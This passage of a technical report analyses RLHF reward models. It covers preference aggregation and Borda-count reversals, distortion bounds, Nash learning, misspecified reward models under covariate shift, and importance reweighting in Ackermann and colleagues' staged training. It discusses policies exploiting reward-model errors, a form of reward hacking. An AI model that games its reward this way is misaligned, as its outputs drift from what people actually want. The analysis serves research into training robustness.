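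A's Borda count exceeds B's by $0.1-0.4\,m(C)$. A therefore comes first only if C makes up less than a quarter of the compared responses, however the rest divides between A and B. A wins the direct contest, but B does much better against C, so each comparison with C helps B. C is the favourite of only one person in ten, and the trained policy may never write it, but its frequency in the old comparisons still determines which of A and B ranks higher.

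Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, reproduced this kind of reversal in training. They generated 2,048 comparisons of colour words from a population in which 40% rank the colours red, green, blue and 60% rank them blue, red, green. With all three colours in the data, RLHF trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to answer "red" almost every time. Without green, the same procedure produced "blue". The weighted Borda count predicts both results, since red leads blue whenever green makes up more than a fifth of the compared responses. Because the experiment used one fixed prompt and one-word answers, it mainly confirms that standard training produces the result the Borda count predicts.

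Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the dependence on C also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. With equal shares of A, B and C, B beats A by 0.600 to 0.567. If the 60% who like A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

Collecting new comparisons changes $m$ and so can change the ranking. If the policy starts by writing C half the time, the first reward model scores B highest. Training then makes C rare, and a second round of comparisons puts A first, where it stays. But the ranking may not settle in the cyclic population from the previous section, where two-thirds majorities prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. When the policy mostly writes $x$, the new comparisons give $z$ the highest score. Once it mostly writes $z$, $y$ scores highest, and once it mostly writes $y$, $x$ does again. With a weak KL penalty,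 the process would never settle, even if each reward model fit fresh on-policy comparisons very well.

### The cost in average usefulness

A reversal between A and B might matter little if people found both responses about equally useful. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility could be lost. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\kappa$ sets how sharply choices respond to utility. (Their symbol for $\kappa$ is $\beta$, which this report uses for the weight of the KL penalty.) The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, so a distortion of 1 means no loss. This ratio is taken for the worst-case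 population, with unlimited comparisons.

If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

for every population. The cause is the curve of the logistic function. Doubling a utility difference less than doubles its effect on the choice probability, so a minority with intense preferences can look the same in the data as a majority with faint ones. Gölz and colleagues suggest $\kappa\approx4.6$, at which a user picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. The bound is then 2.34, which means that even an ideal method may forgo more than half of the achievable usefulness.

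Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF grows at least in proportion to $\kappa$ and never exceeds the square of the general bound. That square is about 5.5 at $\kappa=4.6$. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. The proof of exponential growth relies on the comparison distribution differing from the reference policy.

Three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, give an example of their construction at $\kappa=4.6$. A majority of 96% give them utilities of 0.22, 0 and 1, and the other 4% give them 0, 1 and 0. The average utility is about 0.21 for $a$ and only 0.04 for $b$, and 70% of people's choices between the two favour $a$. But $b$ beats $c$ 4.9% of the time and $a$ beats $c$ only 4.6% of the time, because the minority strongly prefers $b$ to $c$. If $c$ makes up 99% of the compared responses, this small difference outweighs the direct comparisons between $a$ and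 $b$, and the reward model scores $b$ above $a$. This does no harm if the reference policy has a fair chance of writing $c$, because $c$ has both the highest score and the highest average utility. If the reference policy almost never writes $c$, the KL limit keeps it rare, and training moves the policy to $b$ even though $a$ is about five times as useful on average.

A developer could cause a milder version of this problem by reusing comparisons of a stronger model's answers to train a weaker model. The reward model would then score the weaker model's answers almost entirely by how they compare with answers the weaker model can't produce. This is a reason to use comparisons between responses that the policy can produce. However, Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF can get when the comparison distribution equals the reference policy. For that case they have only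 the lower bound that applies without a KL limit.

The guarantee fails if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently, and Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion then has no upper bound at any fixed $\kappa$. Each response faces a different set of opponents, so average win rates aren't comparable. In the A, B, C population, suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C, but almost never A with C. The fit puts A ahead of B by 0.41 points. If they instead compare A with C and B with C, but almost never A with B, the fit puts B ahead of A by 1.79 points. Pipelines that match a strong model's answers with a weak model's, or that pick pairs by their current scores, also don't draw the two responses independently. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

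### Discounting duplicates or giving up the single score

One kind of response often gains weight in the comparisons through near-duplicates. Suppose annotators compare two phrasings of A, two of B and one of C, with all pairs equally likely. C makes up one fifth of the responses, so A ranks first. Adding a second phrasing of C raises its share to one third, and B ranks first. Procaccia and colleagues prove more generally that, under the standard fit, adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the scores of others.

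Procaccia and colleagues' remedy weights each response by how much of the response space lies closer to it than to any other compared response, and multiplies the loss on each pair by both responses' weights. A paraphrase added to the data takes most of its weight from the response it resembles and leaves the other weights nearly unchanged. They prove that adding a paraphrase changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount if it is close enough to the original, provided that each annotator's rewards vary smoothly with the features of the text and that the data reflect the true preference for every pair.

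Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Describe Paris" and simulated annotators who care to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit scored descriptions focused on romance highest on the original data, but scored those about art highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same scores on both datasets. The researchers caution that this does not show how common harmful duplicates are in practice.

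Their weighted loss also approximates the loss from comparing every response in the space, so it comes close to enforcing consistency over all responses. It weights responses by their volume in a space of text features instead of by the policy's probabilities, and the developer has to choose the space and the distance measure. In the main version of the Paris experiment, the space was a cube of embedding vectors (lists of numbers that represent texts), and many points in it may not correspond to any plausible text. If A, B and C occupied equal volumes, the method would rank B first however the responses were sampled, which makes the ranking stable but gives no reason to prefer B to A.

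Another remedy gives up the single score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries, a voting rule that returns a probability distribution over options. A distribution $\pi$ is a maximal lottery if no other distribution beats it more than half the time:

$$\sum_{a,b}\pi(a)\,\pi'(b)\,p(a,b)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\quad\text{for every distribution }\pi'$$

If one response beats every other by a majority, the rule gives it all the probability. In the A, B, C population, A wins in this way whatever the comparison distribution. In the symmetric cycle, each response receives one third. Adding a copy of C gives C no additional influence on A and B.

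Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. It estimates the preference between any two responses directly and searches for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, its solution is a maximal lottery. In their colour experiment, a model trained with a method from this family answered "blue" whether or not the data included green, and gave each colour about a third of the time when preferences were cyclic. In the cyclic case, a model trained with RLHF converged on one arbitrary colour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the stable result as independence of irrelevant alternatives, using the term in Kenneth Arrow's sense, where the collective choice between two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Luce's axiom concerns the odds of choosing one option over another from different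 menus, and the population in their experiment need not satisfy it.

Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning attains the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, for every reference policy, KL limit and comparison distribution that gives each pair some chance of appearing. Their proof compares the learned policy with the most useful policy within the KL limit. The learned policy must beat or tie that policy in direct comparisons, which bounds how much less useful it can be. The comparison distribution affects only how much data the method needs, which grows quickly when some responses are rare. McFadden's result also lets developers choose which responses to compare, but only under IIA, which Nash learning does not require.

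The rival policies also stay within the KL limit, so the method does not need preferences between responses that no permitted policy generates with appreciable probability. But it does need preferences over pairs of responses, and there are far more pairs than responses. Like any method based on comparisons, it can still miss a preference that a minority holds strongly.

### Whether majorities survive in practice

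RLHF has worked well enough to become standard, which is surprising if it often ranks responses against the majority's preference. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that ordinary labelling practice avoids this problem. They assume that every pair of responses to a prompt receives exactly one label, because a second would double the cost. Each recorded preference is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count depends only on how many of the others it beats. A response that beats all the others must therefore rank first, and if the labels form a complete ranking without cycles, the fitted reward model recovers that ranking.

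The theorem is correct, but its "majority" for each pair is one person's answer. Suppose three annotators drawn at random from the A, B, C population each label one of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and so does B. C wins both 4% of the time, and the remaining 24% of cases are cycles. A reward model that fits these labels therefore ranks the population's favourite first in only 36% of cases. The assumption also treats each prompt separately. A real reward model averages labels across many similar prompts, which turns the 0s and 1s back into proportions such as 60% and 90%, so the Borda result applies again.

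Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a by-product of cost. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they propose replacing those labels with the majority label before fitting. Under equal sampling of pairs, this ranks responses by the number of opponents they beat (the Copeland rule). With these labels, a response that beats every other by a majority has the highest weighted Borda count under any $m$, so the top choice no longer depends on the comparison distribution. The lower ranks can still shift with $m$ if the majorities below the winner form a cycle. The replacement also discards the difference between a 51% preference and a 99% preference.

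Many pairs may not be at risk of reversal, which is a more modest defence of current practice. A response that wins a direct comparison can be ranked below the loser only if the loser does better against some third response and that third response is common enough in the data. Correct answers to factual questions probably do better than wrong ones against almost any other response. Reversals are a greater risk for prompts on which people want different things. None of these works measures how common reversals are in real preference data.

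### What "the true reward" can mean without IIA

Under IIA, the true reward is the scale that generates people's choices, and a reward model is right if it recovers that scale. When IIA fails, no such scale exists. One natural substitute is the average of people's individual rewards, but comparisons don't determine it. In the A, B, C population, suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their last at 0 and their middle choice at $v$. A's average is 0.6 and B's is $0.3+0.7v$, so B has the higher average if $v$ exceeds 3/7. If people always choose according to their rankings, the comparisons are the same for every $v$. Noise in people's choices gives some information about how strongly they prefer one response to another, but not enough to determine the average. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two annotators, two responses and perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities,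 no method can recover the average reward for every population.

Siththaranjan and colleagues respond by estimating a distribution of scores for each response. Developers can treat a wide spread as a warning that a single score would hide disagreement. In data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, penalising responses with a wide spread made the model less likely to favour harmful answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving such answers. Developers must still decide how to weigh one group's preferences against another's.

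A standard reward model ranks responses by how often they beat a random draw from a comparison distribution $m$, so its target is well defined once the developer specifies $m$. The target stays fixed during training if $m$ is the reference policy, but changes with every update if $m$ is the current policy, because it is then the probability of beating a response the model currently generates. Both targets are legitimate, but a reward model that estimates one without error can still misrank responses according to the other.

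Part of the ranking doesn't depend on this choice. If $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every possible opponent, and better against some, then $a$ should rank above $b$ under any $m$ that includes all the responses. In the example, A and B both meet this condition relative to C, so a reward model that scored C highest would be wrong for any policy. Only the order of A and B depends on what else annotators see.

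## Estimation theory: a reward model fitted to one policy and used on another

The order of A and B depended on the comparison distribution because no reward scale could reproduce the population's choices, which is one form of misspecification. A reward model is also misspecified if people share a true reward scale but no setting of the model's parameters can express it. Misspecification, whatever its cause, is the main factor in whether a reward model fitted to comparisons of one policy's responses can be used on another's.

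Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, meaning that the inputs come from a new distribution but the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same. Here an input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the annotator's choice between them. Training changes which pairs the policy produces, but annotators would still judge any given pair the same way.

### When the reward model can express the true preferences

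Take one pair of responses. Let $p$ be the true probability that annotators prefer the first, and $q_\theta$ the probability that the reward model predicts. Averaged over annotators' choices, the loss on this pair is

$$-p\log q_\theta-(1-p)\log(1-q_\theta)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)$$

The term $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the choice is and does not depend on the parameters. The KL term is zero when $q_\theta=p$ and positive otherwise. If some setting of the parameters gives $q_\theta=p$ on every pair, that setting minimises the loss on each pair, and therefore the average loss under any comparison distribution. Tian (2024) gives this argument for maximum likelihood in general in *Lecture 3*, and credits the original analysis to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

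A well-specified reward model therefore has the same best fit on the reference policy's responses as on any later policy's, as long as the comparisons vary enough to rule out other parameter settings.

As in McFadden's sampling result, the comparison distribution then affects only how fast the estimate converges. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves, for a large class of such problems, that the excess loss on the new distribution after $n$ comparisons is, up to logarithmic factors, at most about

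$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ is the Fisher information matrix of the comparisons, which measures how precisely one comparison determines each parameter. $\mathcal{I}_T$ is the same matrix for pairs from the new policy, and measures how much an error in each parameter matters for those pairs. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is large when the new policy's responses depend on parameters about which the old comparisons contain little information.

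Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and length, most choices are close calls, and differences in accuracy are unrelated to differences in length. Accuracy varies equally in pairs of responses from the reference policy and from the later policy. Length differs in only one in 100 of the reference policy's pairs, but in all of the later policy's pairs. The trace is then $1+100=101$, compared with 2 if the distributions matched, so the developer needs about fifty times as many comparisons to predict preferences between the later policy's responses equally well.

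The same work proves that no other method, even one designed around the new distribution, can beat ordinary maximum likelihood here by more than a constant factor. If the reward model is well specified, errors on later responses come from a shortage of data. More comparisons from the reference policy would eventually remove these errors, although far fewer might be needed from the later policy.

### When it cannot

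The econometrician Halbert White studied the other case, in which the model cannot match the truth exactly, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). He showed that the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, which may not be the quantity the researcher wants. Shalizi, a statistician who reviewed White's later book on the subject, explains that "consistency" then has to mean convergence to the closest approximation to the truth, as measured by KL divergence. For a reward model, the loss averages that divergence over the compared pairs, so the closest approximation depends on which pairs are compared.

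Suppose that answers are short, medium or long, and that their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The reward model can only add a fixed number of points for each step up in length, so it can't score medium answers highest. The reference policy generates 45% short answers, 45% medium and 10% long. Most of the informative comparisons are therefore between short and medium answers, and the medium answer tends to win. With unlimited data, the fitted value is about 0.35 points per step, which gives long answers the highest score.

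The best policy under this reward model depends on the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty. With $\beta=0.46$, medium answers rise from 45% to their peak of 51%. With $\beta=0.23$, they are back at 45%, with 10% short answers and 45% long ones. With $\beta=0.1$, medium answers fall to 12%, and nearly all the rest are long. This overoptimisation occurs even though there is enough data and the fit has no noise.

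For a policy that writes 10% short answers, 45% medium and 45% long, the best fit has a slope of the same size but opposite sign, about $-0.35$ points per step. On pairs from this policy, the new fit has an average loss of 0.68, while the original fit has a loss of 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving every answer the same score. A reward model with a separate score for each length would have learned the true rewards from either policy's answers.

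A developer could use this contrast to check whether a reward model is well specified. If it is, fits that emphasise different parts of the data converge to the same parameters as the data grow, so a persistent difference is a sign of misspecification. White derived related formal tests. He also warned that the standard statistical tests are invalid under misspecification, so an ordinary confidence interval around a reward model's parameters could be misleading.

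### Why the starting fit is inconsistent for later policies

Ackermann and colleagues apply this theory to RLHF, on the assumption that the reward model is misspecified. Write $\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta)$ for the expected loss when both responses come from the policy $\pi$. With enough comparisons from the reference policy, the estimate converges to $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the minimiser of $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$. But each update needs scores for responses from the current policy $\pi$, and the parameters that fit those responses best are $\theta_\pi$, the minimiser of $\mathcal{L}_\pi$. By definition,

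$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\pi)$$

The two sides are equal when $\pi=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which typically holds only at the first update. After that, the fitted reward model is generally an inconsistent estimate of $\theta_\pi$, so the policy update, which depends on the reward model's scores, becomes inconsistent too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may fail to reach the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

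The conclusion holds if the reward model is misspecified, as the example with three lengths shows. But the argument does not establish how large the loss is, and its "optimal policy" is only the best one according to the reward model with parameters $\theta_\pi$, so people might prefer another. In the example, the best fit for the later policy gives short answers the highest score. A developer who trained a policy hard to maximize that score would get mostly short answers, which are worth as little as long ones.

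### Reweighting the old comparisons

The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, but Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones with importance weights, which count each comparison in proportion to how much more often the current policy would produce that pair. The weight for a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ is

$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

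The probability that annotators choose $y_w$ over $y_l$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the full ratio, so it cancels. The remaining ratio depends only on the two policies, so the developer can compute it without new labels or responses. Multiplying each comparison's loss by this ratio turns an average over the reference policy's pairs into an average over the current policy's pairs.

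In the example, long answers are 4.5 times as common under the later policy as under the reference policy, medium answers are equally common under both, and short answers are 0.22 times as common. A comparison between a medium and a long answer therefore has a weight of 4.5, and one between a short and a medium answer has a weight of 0.22. Weighting raises medium-long pairs from 9% of the comparisons to 40.5% and lowers short-medium pairs from 40.5% to 9%. The weighted fit is $-0.35$ points per step, the same as a fit to new comparisons from the later policy.

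Weighting by the current policy's probability alone, instead of by the ratio, gives a different result. An earlier method, weighted preference optimisation, uses that probability alone to weight comparisons in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant of RLHF that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues show that those weights would be correct only if the compared responses came from a policy that wrote every response equally often. They still describe weighted preference optimisation as a consistent improvement on DPO, but in their main results it outperforms DPO in three of six settings.

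Correct weights have a statistical price. Let $W$ be the largest weight, $N$ the number of comparisons and $C$ the largest possible loss on one pair. For the weighted estimate $\tilde\theta$, Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\pi)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W\,C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

$\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward model could fit $N$ random labels. It shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, usually like $1/\sqrt N$, so the weighted estimate is consistent for $\theta_\pi$ whenever $W$ is finite. But when the largest weight is $W$ instead of 1, the same guarantee takes about $W^2$ times as many comparisons. In the example, $W$ is about 20, for pairs of two long answers, so it takes about 400 times as many. This is a worst-case guarantee,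 and the actual error may be much smaller.

### Why the weights explode

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the weights compound with length. If the current policy makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more likely than the reference policy did, the response becomes about 14,000 times as likely. The weight for a pair of such responses is the product of their individual weights, about 190 million.

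When a few comparisons have enormous weights, the rest have almost no influence. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give an average with the same variance. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, the effective sample size of $N$ comparisons is $Ne^{-s^2}$. With $s=3$, the 278,496 comparisons that Ackermann and colleagues used would have an effective sample size of about 34. Under the same assumption, a KL divergence of 2.25 per response produces that spread. Ackermann and colleagues plot their trained policies on axes that extend to a divergence of 60 in the main comparison and 250 in the one that varies $\beta$.

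At large divergences, the dataset lacks the comparisons that the correction needs. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio on the policy's own responses, so at a divergence of 20 a typical response is about 500 million times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy. If all the policy's responses were like this, the reference policy would produce one about once in 500 million samples, and the dataset contains only about 557,000 responses. The weights are always defined, because a standard language model assigns every response a positive probability, but they can only rebalance responses that annotators have already seen.

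Some methods therefore supply the reward model with information from the current policy during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the latest policy's responses, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses the policy's internal activations.

Ackermann and colleagues keep the old comparisons and limit the weights. Following Shimodaira, they raise each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\eta=0$ counts all comparisons equally, $\eta=1$ applies the full correction, and values in between make the fit more stable than full correction does but add some bias. They also replace the denominator of the ratio with a mixture of 90% of the old distribution and 10% of the new one, which caps the ratio at 10 before they apply the power.

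### Training in stages

Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages. They train the policy for 100,000 sampled responses, refit the reward model with weights for the current policy, and repeat. At each refit they also make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reasoning that the refitted reward model is most accurate near that policy. They also reset the optimiser and the value function, a network that estimates the expected score and so helps identify which responses beat it.

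Moving the reference has an effect of its own, which the formula for the best policy makes explicit. If the first stage reaches its optimum under the reward $r_1$, and the second starts from that policy and reaches its optimum under $r_2$, the result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A single stage would produce this same policy if it used the average of the two reward models and half the KL penalty. The original reward model's errors therefore enter the average at half their size. If the refit changes nothing, so that $r_2=r_1$, the second stage has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

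With three lengths of answer and $\beta=0.23$, the second reward model exactly cancels the first, and the policy returns to where it started. A third stage would push it back towards long answers. Refitting after very small steps would avoid this cycle, and the policy would settle at 51% medium answers, the highest share it can reach by favouring longer or shorter answers. The ideal policy would write almost only medium answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that corrected reward models do not guarantee an optimal policy.

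### Experiments with the staged method

The simplest experiment replaces responses with points in a square. The true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the starting policy samples points from a normal distribution around the centre. The reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units, too small to reproduce the surface. Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed reward model with one that they refitted every 200,000 samples using unflattened weights.

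The fixed reward model ranked pairs from the starting policy well, but its accuracy on the current policy's pairs fell quickly during training. The true reward rose at first, then fell. Each refit made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal. The experiment tests the theory fairly directly, since the reward model is clearly misspecified and the weights are exact. It also makes the correction easy, because in two dimensions a broad starting distribution puts many samples near where later policies go.

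For language models, Ackermann and colleagues used a gold reward, a large reward model that stands in for human judgement. It labelled pairs of responses from the starting policy, and it later judged how often the trained policy's responses beat the reference answers in the dataset. One task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and the other was to answer short chatbot requests. The policies were small open models from the Pythia and Qwen families. Standard training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the largest model, which used a related one. The win rates were:

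| Task and policy | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the other rows come from single runs. The gains on summaries are large, but those on chatbot requests are too small for one run to establish. On a single seed with Pythia 1B, a fourth stage raised the win rate on summaries from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fifth raised it only to 74.9%. Three stages took 653 minutes, a modest increase over the 549 minutes for standard training.

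A policy can exploit quirks of the gold reward model, so Ackermann and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both annotator and judge. It judged each pair in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. Summaries from the policy with standard training won 57.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries, compared with 62.9% for two-stage training and 70.4% for three-stage training. The improvement is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular gold model.

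### How much of the gain comes from reweighting

The staged method changes several things at once, and Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately on a summarisation task with Pythia 1B. With standard training, the win rate was 59.6%. Resetting the value function and the optimiser raised it to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

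Moving the reference alone produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the two-stage method gained. All these figures come from one seed, so the 1.1-point difference could easily be chance. The three-stage method gained 4.2 points more than moving the reference alone, but Ackermann and colleagues do not state how many times the ablation moved the reference, so some of that gap may come from an additional move.

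A weaker penalty probably doesn't explain all of the gain from moving the reference. Ackermann and colleagues ran standard training with five values of $\beta$ from 0.05 down to 0.001. Some values did better than the 0.05 used in the main comparison, but none matched the three-stage method. They note that ProRL, a concurrent method, moves the reference in the same way without correcting the reward model.

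The weight settings give a stronger reason for doubt. All the main language-model experiments used an exponent of $\eta=0.001$. Even without the cap, a pair with a log-ratio of 100 would get a weight of only $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. With the cap, no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times rarer would still have a weight of about 0.90. In the example with three lengths, this exponent changes the weights from 4.5 and 0.22 to 1.0015 and 0.9985, and the best fit stays at about 0.35 points per step instead of changing sign.

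The refitted reward model is therefore almost the same as the one that refitting the same comparisons without weights would give. Refitting might still help. If the two fits differ by chance, a policy that has learned to exploit the errors of the first must then score well under the second, and the two-stage formula shows that the result depends on the average of the two. Ackermann and colleagues tested neither refitting without weights nor combining the moved reference with the resets, so their results can't distinguish this benefit from a small effect of reweighting.

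The win rate shows no upward trend as the weights get stronger. In a set of single-seed runs with two stages, it was 74.3% with $\eta=0.001$ and no cap, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01, and 72.2% with 0.03, compared with 64.4% for standard training. These settings range from almost no correction to a substantial one, since at $\eta=0.03$ a log-ratio of 100 gives a weight of about 20. If reweighting caused the improvement, stronger weights might be expected to help more, at least until they made the fit unstable.

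Ackermann and colleagues suggest that an exponent of 0.001 roughly corresponds to the geometric mean of the ratios over a response's tokens. For their chatbot responses of 106 tokens, the geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.009 for a single response, or half that for a pair.

The theory also implies that the reward model should follow the policy as closely as possible, but refitting it every 10,000 samples worked much worse than refitting it every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, because it is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset. That is plausible, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more up-to-date reward model helps.

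The experimental design should otherwise have favoured a correction. The gold reward model has 8 billion parameters, and the reward models trained to imitate it were much smaller. The response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred, but a Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards never predicts a choice with certainty. The reward models were therefore misspecified from the start. The distributions also differed before the first update, because the compared responses were sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and the training responses at 0.7, which favours more probable words.

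A direct test would measure how often reward models fitted with and without the weights correctly rank pairs of responses from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues report this accuracy for the points in the square, where the full weights improved it, but not for any language model. Their language-model results support moving the KL reference during training, and perhaps refitting the reward model. The evidence that reweighting old comparisons makes a reward model more accurate on a later policy's responses comes from the theory and the two-dimensional example.

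## Learning theory: which responses the reward model must get right

Fitting a reward model to the current policy's responses makes sense only if its errors on other responses do little harm. Learning theory supports that assumption for a single policy update but not for a whole training run, because many small updates can together lead the policy to generate responses it almost never generated at the start.

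### One update and many

A trainer changes the policy's parameters in the direction of the policy gradient. For one prompt $x$, this is

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\Big(\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-b\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more probable, and $b$ is a baseline, typically the average of the other terms in the inner brackets. The trainer estimates the expectation from sampled responses alone, which is the basis of the on-policy view.

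Suppose the reward model scores a set of responses $\Delta$ points too high, and the current policy generates one of them with probability $q$. The error changes the expected gradient by $q\Delta$ times the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the set. If $q$ is one in a million, this change is negligible, and a trainer who samples 100,000 responses has a 90% chance of drawing none from the set. So for one small update, the reward model only needs to be right about responses the policy is likely to generate.

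Over many updates the effect compounds. An idealised form of training multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\eta\,\hat r)$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the overrated responses all score $\Delta$ points above the others, $\eta\Delta=0.1$, and there is no KL penalty. The odds of the policy producing an overrated response then grow by about 10% per step. If the probability starts at one in a million, it reaches one in a thousand after about 70 steps, one half after about 140, and 99% after about 185. After 70 steps, a check of a few hundred responses from the policy would probably find nothing wrong.

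Real training relies on samples, so it may never sample an isolated string that the policy writes once in a billion responses. It can much more easily produce a habit such as padding. If the reward model scores slightly longer answers slightly higher, training makes them common, and the policy then starts to produce even longer ones. The calculations below describe exact training, so they fit broad habits better than isolated strings.

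### How much overrating it takes

With a KL penalty, growth stops at the best policy for the reward model, which gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$. Suppose a set $S$ has probability $q$ under the reference policy, every response in $S$ scores $\Delta$ points above the rest, and the rest have equal scores. The best policy writes a response from $S$ with probability

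$$\pi(S)=\frac{q\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

This is one half when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens at

$$\Delta=\beta\ln\frac{1-q}{q}\approx\beta\ln\frac1q$$

If the responses in $S$ are really no better than the rest, $\Delta$ is the amount by which the reward model overrates them. The threshold rises only with the logarithm of their rarity:

| Probability of $S$ under the reference policy | Threshold with $\beta=0.05$ | Threshold with $\beta=0.5$ |
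|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.35 points | 3.5 points |
| One in a million | 0.69 points | 6.9 points |
| One in a trillion | 1.4 points | 14 points |

A lead of 0.69 points means the reward model predicts that annotators will prefer a response two times in three, which is an ordinary mistake about a response unlike any in the data. A lead of 6.9 points means it predicts that they will prefer the response 999 times in 1,000. The policy also changes abruptly around the threshold. With $\beta=0.05$ and $q$ at one in a million, it writes responses from $S$ 5% of the time at a lead of 0.54 points and 95% at 0.84.

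The threshold is higher if some of the other responses also score well, because they gain probability too. If $\beta=0.5$ and the other scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the set must score 7.9 points above their mean instead of 6.9. The comparisons are unlikely to reveal the problem. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 responses, so if the reference policy generates a response from the set once in a million times, the dataset has a 2% chance of including one.

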